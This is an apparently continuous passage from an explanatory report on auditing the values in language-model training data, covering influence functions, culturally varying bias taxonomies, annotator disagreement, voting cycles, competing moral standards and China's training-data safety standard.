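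The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the document, but nobody could do this for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead. For a training document *z* and a piece of model output *q*, the basic formula is

influence = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

L is the model's error in predicting a text, and ∇L is the rate at which that error changes with each parameter. H describes how the average error over the training set curves as the parameters change. The score is high if learning from *z* would change the parameters in a way that also makes *q* more probable. The score uses H to correct for how easily training can move the parameters in each direction.

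The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change would reduce the error, which is rarely true of a language model. H is also far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers use approximations. Tracing values raises a further problem because the method estimates the effect of removing one document at a time. If 10,000 articles express the same opinion, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each could get a low score even though together they produced that opinion in the model.

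In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions under controlled conditions. They trained one model on data that included sentences with a certain feature, such as a grammatical construction, and another with all those sentences removed. They therefore knew which sentences had taught the first model the feature, and could check whether influence functions identified them. The sentences ranked highest were relevant on average, but many did not contain the feature.

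Their largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Olmo 3's training mixture, and they scored only a sample of about five million sentences. In earlier work that they cite, which used models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study, an ordinary keyword search was better at finding such documents. Values are likely to be harder to trace than facts, because no particular sentence has to state them.

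The answer also depends on the attribution method. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a comparison in which no method was best at all the tasks, which included filtering for toxicity and bias. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For now, influence functions can suggest which documents to examine, but an auditor would need to retrain a model without those documents to confirm that they mattered.

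Such tests are worthwhile even for small groups of documents, because a few hundred can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

### Which values content can predict

The content of training data best predicts a model's opinions when many documents express those opinions openly. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mainly in one country. By that reasoning, the same percentage of government-slanted text should worry an auditor more in the Turkmen part of a corpus than in the English part, where a model can learn from many competing sources.

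An auditor should be more cautious about predicting one kind of value from another. When Liu and colleagues changed the mixture of political and religious opinions in the training data, the models' scores on standard tests of social bias did not change consistently. A finding that a corpus leans towards one party is therefore weak evidence about how a model will portray women or ethnic minorities.

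Content is the least reliable guide to what a model will learn when another model wrote or selected the data. Text written by people does not come from a copy of the student model, so the subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues found is mainly a concern for model-generated data. For such data, an auditor needs to know which model produced it, what instructions that model had, and whether it shares a base model with the student. The documents may not reveal any of this, so developers have to keep records. If the teacher model is still available, asking it about its opinions is also likely to be more informative than looking for them in the arithmetic it generated.

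## Why lists of biases differ between cultures

An auditor looking for prejudice in a corpus needs a bias taxonomy, a list of the groups, attributes and kinds of statement that the audit will count as biased. Researchers in different countries have drawn up quite different lists. They can disagree about which groups belong on the list, whether a claim is a stereotype, and whether a statement is offensive. An American auditor might leave out caste. An Indian auditor might include caste but not know a saying about one caste that is common two states away. Two people who both know the saying might disagree about whether it is an insult.

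Adding a missing group to a list is easy once somebody points out the omission. A survey can show whether people recognise a stereotype and how many find a statement offensive, but not whether they are right to find it offensive. Researchers built most of the lists below to test models, but an auditor could also use them to choose search terms for a corpus or to instruct a classifier.

### Caste and other omitted categories

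One influential list comes from *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), a set of 1,508 pairs of English sentences. In each pair, one sentence is more stereotyping than the other, mostly about historically disadvantaged groups. The pairs cover nine types of bias against protected groups in the United States: race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability, physical appearance and socioeconomic status.

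The American list does not include caste. A caste is a ranked social group that people are born into and traditionally marry within. Dalits, whom the system places below all the castes, face discrimination in India over jobs, loans and much else. An auditor who applied the American list to a collection of Indian newspapers could miss any contempt for Dalits.

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, most of them in India, who had worked on social justice or with marginalised communities for 10 to 30 years. It concludes that work on fairness in India has to examine caste, gender and religion, whereas most research had concentrated on race and gender, the two divisions that dominate American debate. Of 138 papers at a leading conference on fairness in 2019 and 2020, only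 one dealt substantially with a non-Western country.

The American list includes religion, but an auditor could not reuse those entries unchanged in India. Christians are the largest religious group in the United States and a small minority in India, so a test that contrasts disadvantaged groups with advantaged ones would need different pairs. Lists can also differ by region within a country. *AmchiBias* (2026), for example, covers stereotypes about groups within the Indian state of Goa, in English and Konkani.

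A list of biases that omits caste can miss serious problems. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) asked models questions that could not be answered from the accompanying text, and hinted at people's identities instead of stating them. On a bias score where zero means no bias, caste averaged 0.60 across the open-weight models, the highest of any category. Two commercial models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, scored 0.23 and 0.15.

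Sambasivan and colleagues doubt that a longer list of biases would be enough. About half of India's population had no internet access when they wrote, and the available data mostly described middle-class men. An auditor who adds caste to the list can measure what other people write about Dalits, but not what Dalits would have written if more of them had been online.

Other countries have their own social divisions. *A Japanese Benchmark for Evaluating Social Bias in Reasoning* (2026) includes education, region, and food and drink among its ten categories. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that surnames in Santiago, Chile, can signal social class, which an auditor searching for words like "rich" and "poor" would miss. *WarBias* (2026) covers veterans and people displaced by the war in Ukraine, two groups missing from earlier lists. A list can therefore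 become outdated even in the country that produced it. Political categories also vary by country. Ceron and colleagues, for instance, defined left and right in American terms.

### Stereotypes that do not translate

People who agree on which groups to check for bias may still know different stereotypes about them. *French CrowS-Pairs* (Névéol, Dupont and colleagues, 2022) tested this by translating the sentences in the American CrowS-Pairs dataset by hand and adapting them to France. It kept 1,467 of the 1,508 pairs, and judged 24 of the others too closely tied to American culture and 17 untranslatable. One sentence depended on the Ku Klux Klan, for example, and the stereotype that police officers love doughnuts does not exist in France.

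The share of pairs kept, 97%, may overstate how similar the two countries' stereotypes are, because the translators changed names in 361 pairs and in some they changed the group as well. For example, "Mexicans love to cook tacos" became a French sentence about Moroccans and couscous. When volunteers sorted the translated sentences into categories, 18% of their judgements were that a sentence had nothing to do with any bias.

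The team also asked French speakers for stereotypes, and 26 volunteers supplied 210 usable ones. Only 3% of these concerned ethnicity or skin colour, compared with about 31% of the translated pairs. The team filed several about people from Paris or Brittany under "nationality" because the American list had no category for regions. The volunteers came mainly through calls to the French research community, so their contributions are weak evidence of how common each stereotype is in France.

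*SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) started with speakers of many languages instead of an American list. Its 43 contributors wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived, then translated them into English and then into the other languages. The dataset contains 304 stereotypes in 16 languages and records where, across 37 regions, people would recognise each one. Because the stereotypes were translated, the presence of one in French doesn't imply that anyone in France believes it.

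The grammar caused more trouble than the meaning. Many bias tests swap one group for another in a fixed sentence and compare a model's responses. In English, "women are nice" becomes "men are nice", but in French the adjective also changes, from *gentilles* to *gentils*, so the sentences differ in two places. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a later study, needed stereotypes that named the group first and left the rest of the sentence unchanged when the group was swapped. Only 194 of the 304 qualified in English and 158 in Chinese.

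In *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) used language models to draft a much larger list. They showed the models known stereotypes and collected 80,977 new candidates, each linking a nationality or regional identity to an attribute. For each of eight world regions, they kept the 1,000 candidates most distinctive of particular countries. Three annotators living in the region then said whether they recognised each claim as a common opinion, regardless of whether they agreed with it. At least one annotator recognised 7,750 of the claims, which cover 179 groups, but all three recognised only 1,171, so requiring all three to recognise a claim makes the list about 85% shorter.

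Jha and colleagues also asked people who identified with a group from each region but lived in North America. Their answers sometimes differed sharply from those of people in the region itself:

| Stereotype | Annotators in the region who knew it | Annotators in North America who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Italians as gangsters | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Colombians as poor | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Nepalese as mountaineers | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
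| Japanese as greedy | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Each group had three annotators, so any single row could be due to chance. Across the whole list, at least 10% of the stereotypes for each region were known only to the annotators in North America. An auditor who recruits immigrants to represent their countries of origin may therefore learn the stereotypes that immigrants encounter abroad but miss some that are common in those countries.

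### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Researchers often report how far annotators agree, but the simplest figure can be misleading. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 documents, each flags 10 as hateful, and they agree on 5 of those:

| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First annotator does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
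| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They gave the same label to 90 documents, so their raw agreement is 90%. Most of that agreement comes from documents that neither flagged. Of the 15 documents that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only five.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If each annotator flagged 10% of the documents at random, both would flag the same 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass the same 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

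Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If each annotator had flagged 50 documents, 45 of them in common, raw agreement would again be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Prejudice against a particular group is rare in most corpora, so an auditor who reports only raw agreement can make very unreliable labels look reliable.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of annotators. It was 0.41 for the French volunteers who sorted stereotypes into categories, which Névéol and colleagues took as a sign that the task was difficult and ill-defined.

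Neither measure explains why people disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes differences of opinion from mistakes by whether annotators would stand by their labels after a second look. An annotator who missed sarcasm would withdraw the label, while one who noticed it and found it harmless would keep it. Better instructions or more careful reading may remove the mistakes, but differences of opinion would remain.

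### Who finds a statement offensive

The SeeGULL list includes a score for how offensive each stereotype is, but all the annotators who gave these scores were in North America. Its finding that the most offensive stereotypes concern people from Sub-Saharan Africa therefore reflects North American judgements, and people in Lagos or Nairobi might rank the stereotypes differently.

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each of the 4,554 comments.

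The regions split evenly on some comments. One comment blamed feminism for the participation of transgender students in sport. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries labelled it offensive, but majorities in Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian cultural sphere and the region around China did not. North America and Western Europe disagreed, so "Western values" would not have predicted the result. However, a region's majority could be just two people out of three, so some of these splits are probably accidental.

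On a chance-corrected scale like kappa's, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 between people in the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people in different regions. People from the same region therefore agreed only slightly more often than people from different regions. The researchers chose half the comments because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary web pages would probably be higher.

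Much of the disagreement thus lies within countries and regions. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find posts that were prejudiced against Black people less offensive (correlation −0.51), as did people with more conservative politics (−0.37). The annotator's race mattered less. On average, Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59.

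Part of the link with racist beliefs follows almost automatically from what the study measured. The scale partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with that claim is unlikely to find it offensive. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, the link with racist beliefs was still significant, but the link with political leaning was not.

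People with high scores for racist beliefs were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. If such people labelled a classifier's training examples, the classifier could understate hostility towards Black people in a corpus and overstate the toxicity of what Black people write. Sap and colleagues found some sign of this in Perspective, one of the toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested as a filter. Its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people with high scores for racist beliefs.

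However, an annotator's identity does not always predict their labels. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalysed POPQUORN, a collection of offensiveness ratings, and found that no annotator characteristic had a reliable effect on its own. Features of the text, such as the number of hateful or vulgar words, explained more. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. An auditor who recruits one person from each country may therefore miss the main differences of opinion.

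### What majority voting removes

Researchers usually collect several labels for each document and keep the most common one. This works well when people make random mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out, but it can erase the judgement of a minority. Suppose only one group finds a phrase insulting, and it makes up a fifth of potential annotators. With three annotators chosen at random, the chance that a majority flags the phrase is about 10%. With five it is 6%, and with eleven it is 1%. Adding annotators makes the final label more consistent but less likely to reflect the minority's view.

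*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) made it possible to see the individual ratings behind a majority vote. In one part of the study, people in the United States and India judged 990 conversations between a person and a chatbot. In another, 104 Americans of varied ages and ethnic groups each judged the same 350 conversations. They checked for harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and other problems. About a third of their ratings were "unsafe", but a majority vote would label a conversation "safe" even if a third of the annotators considered it unsafe.

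An expert in online safety also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five others checked the label. The expert's label differed from the majority vote in 34% of cases. In 30% of all conversations the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. The experts write the guidelines for such work and may have applied them more strictly than the public would, so their labels are not necessarily the correct ones.

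Sometimes the disagreement is narrower than it looks. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In a separate test set, 42.6% of the disputed posts had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels. The annotators all objected to those posts and differed only on severity, so an auditor who needed one category for abuse could combine the two labels and lose little.

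An auditor can also keep all the labels. Jha and colleagues released each annotator's answers instead of taking a majority vote, so that users could set their own threshold. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic dialects, describes methods for training and testing classifiers on the spread of labels. A corpus audit could then report the share of annotators who objected to each kind of statement. Reporting by group would also help, but members of the same group disagree too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that attitudes to reclaimed slurs vary within the communities that use them. If an auditor asks one gay annotator to speak for all gay people, the audit again leaves out minority views, this time those within the group.

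### Whether a common taxonomy is possible

Despite these differences, the same studies contain a good deal of evidence that a taxonomy could work across cultures. In SHADES, the stereotype that "kids are pure at heart" was first written in Hindi, but contributors recognised it in more than 30 of the 37 regions. Gender stereotypes were by far the most widely shared, though partly because contributors wrote so many of them. For every region in SeeGULL, people living there and people in North America both recognised at least 10% of the stereotypes. Névéol and colleagues kept all nine American categories, although they had to broaden one to fit Brittany.

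Lists from different cultures overlap more in their broad categories than in the entries under them. Many societies have stereotypes about women, foreigners and the poor, but the content varies. This suggests a taxonomy with shared headings and local entries. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), which tests image generators, takes this approach, with ten headings, including mockery, religion and politics, and material from six world regions. The developers aimed for about 2,000 local items per region but fell short in East Asia, the Middle East and North America, where they found less material that was well documented.

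Shared headings must be specific to be useful. An auditor could file caste under socioeconomic status, but a low average bias score for that heading might then hide severe prejudice against Dalits. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) instead makes caste one of nine types of bias and divides it into themes such as occupation, education and appearance. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) separates all 34 of China's provincial-level regions, whereas earlier work generally treated region as a single category.

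The people a stereotype describes can help adapt a list of biases to their own culture. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) collected 430 experiences of bias in German-speaking settings from 103 queer people and turned them into 387 pairs of sentences. Being told that queerness was a phase was among the most frequent reports. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) started from an American list and asked Dutch LGBTQ+ people to rate each stereotype's relevance and harm and to suggest new ones. This keeps the Dutch and American lists comparable while letting people correct the American one. Such surveys depend on who volunteers, so they are better at finding missing stereotypes than at measuring how common a stereotype is.

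Some recent multilingual work still relies on raters in a single country. *StereoTales* (2026) covers ten languages and 19 personal attributes, but the 247 people who rated its stereotypes were all in the United Kingdom.

Local material also makes comparisons harder. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) uses 12,000 examples from posts originally written in English, Spanish, French or German. These examples preserve local wording, but a difference between the French and German results could come from the language or from the examples. Translated sentences avoid that problem and can reveal differences that testing in English would miss. *WarBias* tested the same items in English and Ukrainian and found that four of six models preferred stereotypical sentences about at least one group in Ukrainian, while the English results were mostly balanced. An auditor can use translated items to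 compare languages and local items to find biases missing from the shared list, provided the two sets of results stay separate.

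## Whose standard an audit should apply

A survey can show how many people in Lagos or Lyon find a statement offensive, but an auditor who wants to call a corpus biased still has to decide whose answer counts. A sceptic could argue that no decision would be good enough:

1. A bias audit needs a standard.
2. The people whom a training corpus affects share no standard.
3. An audit has no authority over people who reject its standard.
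4. So no audit has authority over everyone it affects.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of verdicts about bias, because bias is a departure from a norm, but it isn't true of measurements. The argument therefore doesn't rule out counting what the data contains.

The second premise is true of any detailed list of biases, since people disagree about such lists both between and within countries. It is less true of basic moral beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), nearly all ethicists accept, for example, that pain is bad and that parents have a responsibility to look after their children. Many moral disputes are also partly about facts. People may take opposite sides on the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Similarly, two critics could agree that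 a corpus should describe vaccines accurately but disagree about whether it does, because they have different beliefs about vaccines. Evidence could in principle settle that dispute without either critic changing standards.

Even so, whatever standard an auditor picks, somebody will reject it, even if it forbids only calls for genocide. This makes the third premise hard to accept, because it gives everyone a veto. A movement that wants to expel a religious minority could strip an audit of its authority just by rejecting the rule against calling for that.

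The third premise also conflates two kinds of authority. An audit has authority as evidence if the auditor measured accurately, and people who dislike the result may still have good reason to believe it. Authority to act on a verdict, for instance by making a developer delete documents, requires a justification to the people who bear the consequences, but they need not all agree. According to the public reason view in political philosophy, a government may use coercion only if it can justify doing so by principles that all citizens could reasonably accept. Because of the word "reasonably", people who refuse to treat others as equals have no veto, although people may then disagree about who is being reasonable.

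The sceptic's argument therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion. An audit can have authority over people who dislike its standard, but the auditor should give them a better reason for using it than personal conviction.

### What disagreement shows about moral truth

One such reason would be that the standard is correct. Many people doubt that a moral standard can be correct, because moral beliefs vary so much around the world. The philosopher John Mackie developed this thought in 1977 in his "argument from relativity". He thought the differences in moral codes between societies, periods and social classes reflected ways of life, so that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He found this more plausible than the idea that all societies perceive the same objective values, most of them badly. He took it as support for his view that there are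 no moral facts.

Mackie accepted that moral disagreement alone does not prove that there are no moral facts, since scientists also disagree and nobody concludes that there are no scientific facts. His explanation of the disagreement, that people approve of monogamy because they practise it, does not prove it either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that could be true whether or not monogamy is objectively better. At most, the explanation removes one reason for believing in moral facts, because it does not need them.

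Defenders of moral truth explain the variety in other ways. Some disagreements may be only apparent. Two societies that differ over polygamy, for example, may be applying the same deeper principle if polygamy suits the conditions of only one of them. Self-interest, prejudice or careless thinking may explain other disagreements. Derek Parfit added that people have been reasoning about ethics without religion for a fairly short time, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement. Some questions that once divided people, such as slavery, are already much less controversial.

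Disagreements that would survive full information and careful reasoning are harder to explain. One possible example comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who found a "culture of honour" among white Americans in the South that permits harsh responses to minor insults. They traced it to settlers descended from herders, who had deterred thieves with a reputation for violent revenge. Neither Southerners nor Northerners seem to have made an obvious factual mistake. But nobody has shown that the difference would remain if both groups examined their beliefs thoroughly, so philosophers still dispute the example.

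An auditor therefore cannot infer from a survey of 21 countries that everyone's judgement of offensiveness is equally good. Some of the annotators may be right, though the survey cannot show which ones.

### Why a true standard would not settle who decides

Even if moral truths exist and one auditor has found them, other people would have no way to confirm it. One auditor might be certain that traditional teaching about the roles of men and women demeans women, while another is certain that attacks on that teaching demean believers. Each would flag documents that the other wants to protect, and a developer who knew that one of them was right still could not tell which.

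In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) makes a similar argument about AI in general. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he holds that reasonable people have different beliefs about what matters, so even someone who discovered the true morality would probably not persuade everyone through evidence and argument. Building that morality into a powerful technology would impose it on the people who remained unconvinced. Gabriel concludes that the problem is "political not metaphysical".

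Relativism would not solve that problem either. Even if each culture's standard were correct for that culture, an auditor would still have to choose one for a corpus with text from a hundred countries. The auditor cannot follow every standard when two of them require opposite decisions about the same document.

Gabriel therefore asks how people who still disagree could choose principles fairly, and he considers three approaches. People might find principles they already support for different reasons, which Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". They might ask what they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Or they might combine their views through voting and discussion.

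The veil of ignorance is easy to apply to a corpus. Someone who did not know whether she would be a Dalit or a Brahmin, or a Democrat or a Republican, would probably reject a standard that protected only one group in either pair. She would also want separate results for small groups, since she might belong to one. But the veil does not settle whether to delete hostile documents or keep them as a record, because people who imagine the same uncertainty can still weigh protection and free expression differently.

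Gabriel also says a good process should be fair, include everyone willing to cooperate, and produce detailed guidance that covers most cases and keeps its support over time. It should also leave room to correct serious moral errors, because earlier societies accepted great injustices and today's may too. No existing standard meets all these criteria.

### Human rights and national law

Suppose an auditor finds 10,000 documents about a religious minority in a corpus. In 200 of them, the writer calls for expelling the minority from the country, and in another 3,000, the writer describes its customs as backward. These counts are accurate, but the auditor still has to say whether the corpus is biased against the minority.

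A human rights standard would count the 200 documents against the corpus, but probably not the 3,000. Human rights have unusually wide support. Gabriel recounts that scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. People can support the same right because they consider life sacred, see the right as part of a contract with the state, or think it promotes welfare. An auditor who objects to calls for expulsion can therefore appeal to reasons that people in many cultures already accept.

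The main weakness of human rights as a standard is that they settle few of the questions an auditor faces. The most widely supported rights protect people from harm, and they do not determine how many conservative documents a corpus should contain. Rights to goods such as education and healthcare offer more guidance, but they have less support in practice. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so an auditor would have to work out what they imply for a collection of text.

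People can also agree on principles while disagreeing about what they mean. Gabriel cites a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 AI ethics documents. The documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed considerably over how to interpret these principles and whom they applied to. Companies had written the largest share, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

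National law is more specific. Courts interpret it, outsiders can look it up, and in a democracy voters can replace the people who wrote it. When TildeOpen's developers removed the websites of banned broadcasters, they could cite a legal duty that did not depend on their own opinions. A national law against incitement might settle the status of the 200 documents in the imaginary corpus.

But a law can be unjust. Russian law suppresses sympathetic writing about LGBT people, so an auditor who applied it would treat a gay Russian's account of growing up as a defect in the corpus. Gabriel argues that controlling a territory does not by itself give anyone the right to determine how AI is used there. Developers also usually train one model for many countries, and a document that is illegal in one may be legal in another. An auditor can use the law to check a developer's legal compliance, but it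 is a weak standard for deciding whether the corpus is fair.

### Affected groups and public deliberation

Members of the minority could judge the corpus themselves. They know from experience which descriptions of their customs tend to accompany threats, and they would suffer if a model repeated those descriptions. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that affected communities should be able to influence a system's objectives before its release, instead of only reporting harm afterwards. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues more broadly that principles for AI are legitimate only if people have a recognised right to discuss and influence them, and that open discussion can bring up considerations that experts missed.

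One corpus affects many groups. Some of the 3,000 documents might be by women who left the community and describe how it treated them. Both they and the remaining members have a stake in whether the model learns from those documents, so asking the people affected does not determine which standard to apply. People's judgements can also reflect the treatment they are used to. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone with a life of misfortune may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than others. An audit that relied only on complaints could therefore understate harm to the people treated worst.

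Public deliberation would bring all these groups into one process. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tried this with a language model in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They collected statements from members of the public, turned them into a "constitution" (a written list of principles), and trained a model to follow it. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed at least as well as one trained on a constitution written by the company Anthropic. Public involvement also has a moral advantage, because people have more reason to accept a rule if they had an equal say in it.

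However, the constitution governed how the model should behave, not which documents it should learn from. An auditor could not use a rule such as "do not demean religious groups" to decide whether 3,000 documents describing a minority's customs as backward were too many. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also objects that the process is a form of majority rule. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a system can reflect majority values and still impose serious burdens on minorities. If most participants thought the minority's customs were backward, they might see no bias in the corpus.

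### When majority votes form a cycle

Majority voting can also fail to produce a stable answer. Suppose three groups of equal size have to decide whether a developer should remove the 3,000 documents, rebalance the corpus by adding more favourable documents, or keep the corpus as it is.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the minority | Remove | Rebalance | Keep |
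| Historians | Rebalance | Keep | Remove |
| Free speech campaigners | Keep | Remove | Rebalance |

The members of the minority want the documents removed but would accept some balance. The historians want a fuller record and consider deletion the worst outcome. The campaigners oppose any interference but would rather have an open rule about removal than a developer quietly adjusting the training mixture.

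The groups then vote on two options at a time:

- Remove beats rebalance, with the votes of the minority and the campaigners.
- Rebalance beats keep, with the votes of the minority and the historians.
- Keep beats remove, with the votes of the historians and the campaigners.

Whichever option the developer adopts, two thirds of the voters prefer another. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If the groups first choose between removing and rebalancing, removing wins that round and then loses to keeping. If they first choose between rebalancing and keeping, rebalancing wins that round and then loses to removing. The option that enters last always wins, so a chairperson who knows the rankings can pick the outcome.

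A points system does not help here. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, every option gets three points.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In the twentieth, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few mild conditions, such as following unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate the result. Gabriel regards such theorems as a serious obstacle to simply adding up people's values.

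Voting is still useful even though it can produce cycles. If three groups ranked three options at random, the chance of a cycle would be only about 5.6%. Discussion can also remove a cycle. If the campaigners came to see rebalancing as a compromise and moved it to second place, it would beat both other options. But a developer who reports that "the public chose" a standard should also publish the alternatives, the rankings and the voting procedure, because a different procedure might have led to a different choice.

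### Several standards, or no verdict

An auditor can report the result under several standards instead of choosing one. Under the human rights standard, 2% of the documents about the minority are hostile. If the minority's members also consider the 3,000 documents hostile, the figure under their standard is 32%. Readers can see both figures and why they differ.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) develops this idea for language models and distinguishes three kinds of pluralism, which *Whose Alignment?* (2026) summarises. An "Overton" model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, a "distributional" model reflects how common each view is in a population, and a "steerable" model adopts whichever perspective the user specifies. An audit report could similarly give a verdict under every reasonable standard, add how many people support each standard, or let readers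 apply their own.

Someone must still decide which standards are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that "reasonable" is hard to define, and that a badly chosen range of standards can create false balance. An auditor who gave equal space to a standard that treats the minority as subhuman would make it look respectable, while one who left out every unpopular standard would return to majority rule. A developer also has to train on one particular corpus, and so must decide whether to include the 3,000 documents, however many verdicts the report lists.

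The remaining option is for the auditor to publish the counts, the labelling rules and some examples, and leave readers to judge. The sceptic's argument does not apply, because the auditor claims no authority over anybody's values. People with opposing views can check the same figures without having to trust the auditor's politics.

Disclosure still requires choosing what to count. An auditor who never looked for documents about the minority would have nothing to disclose about it, and the omission would be hard to notice. Publishing figures also does not oblige anyone to act on them. *Justice After Identity* warns that language models may fall back on "safe abstractions that avoid deciding whose interests must yield". An auditor can do the same, for instance by publishing a long table about a corpus full of calls for expulsion but declining to call the corpus hostile.

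The best standard therefore depends on the decision. Human rights give an auditor strong grounds for a clear verdict on the 200 calls for expulsion, because few people who accept others as equals could object. National law is the right standard for a report on legal compliance. An auditor has no comparable grounds for a single verdict on the 3,000 documents about customs, and should report the main competing judgements, including those of the minority. The developer must then decide what to do and explain the decision publicly, so that people who disagree know whom to argue with.

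### China's standard for training data

Some governments have already chosen a standard. China's is in GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued by the Standardization Administration of China, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers training data, models and the services that companies offer to the public. It builds on a technical document from February 2024 that already dealt with "corpus safety", according to a translation of the same title by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

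The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography. The second group covers discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, plus a category for other kinds. Unlike the American list in CrowS-Pairs, it includes region but not sexual orientation. The other groups cover commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medicine.

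Content with any of the 29 risks in the first four groups counts as "illegal and unhealthy". Developers apply this label in several steps:

1. Before collecting data from a source, they check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, they may not collect from that source.
2. After collection, they sample again and discard any source that exceeds the same limit.
3. They filter all the remaining data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.

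An appendix "for reference" describes how to test the result. Assessors review at least 4,000 randomly selected items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also screen at least 10% of the data with keywords or classifiers, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. The keyword list should contain at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk under "socialist core values" and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Developers should update it every week.

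The manual sample is large enough to measure the overall rate to within about 0.6 percentage points if 4% of the text is unacceptable. The result of the software check, however, depends as much on the classifier's accuracy as on the corpus. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of acceptable documents, a corpus with no unacceptable documents would fail. If it made no false flags but found only 40% of the unacceptable documents, a corpus in which 5% were unacceptable would pass, because only 2% would be flagged. The manual check would almost certainly catch this second error, provided the readers applied the list correctly. Neither check reveals much about small languages, since a language with 1% of the text would supply only about 40 of the 4,000 items.

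The list has a larger gap as a test for bias, because it counts only forbidden content. The scripted newspaper articles that Waight and colleagues studied would presumably pass, so a corpus could score 100% even if it contained no other view of Chinese politics. Criticism of the government, by contrast, might count as harming the national image.

A companion standard covers pretraining and post-training data. In the draft, "safety" includes censoring text that criticises Communist Party rule or presents China unfavourably, according to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text when it published its translation. Outsiders may therefore be unable to read some of the rules they would want to dispute.

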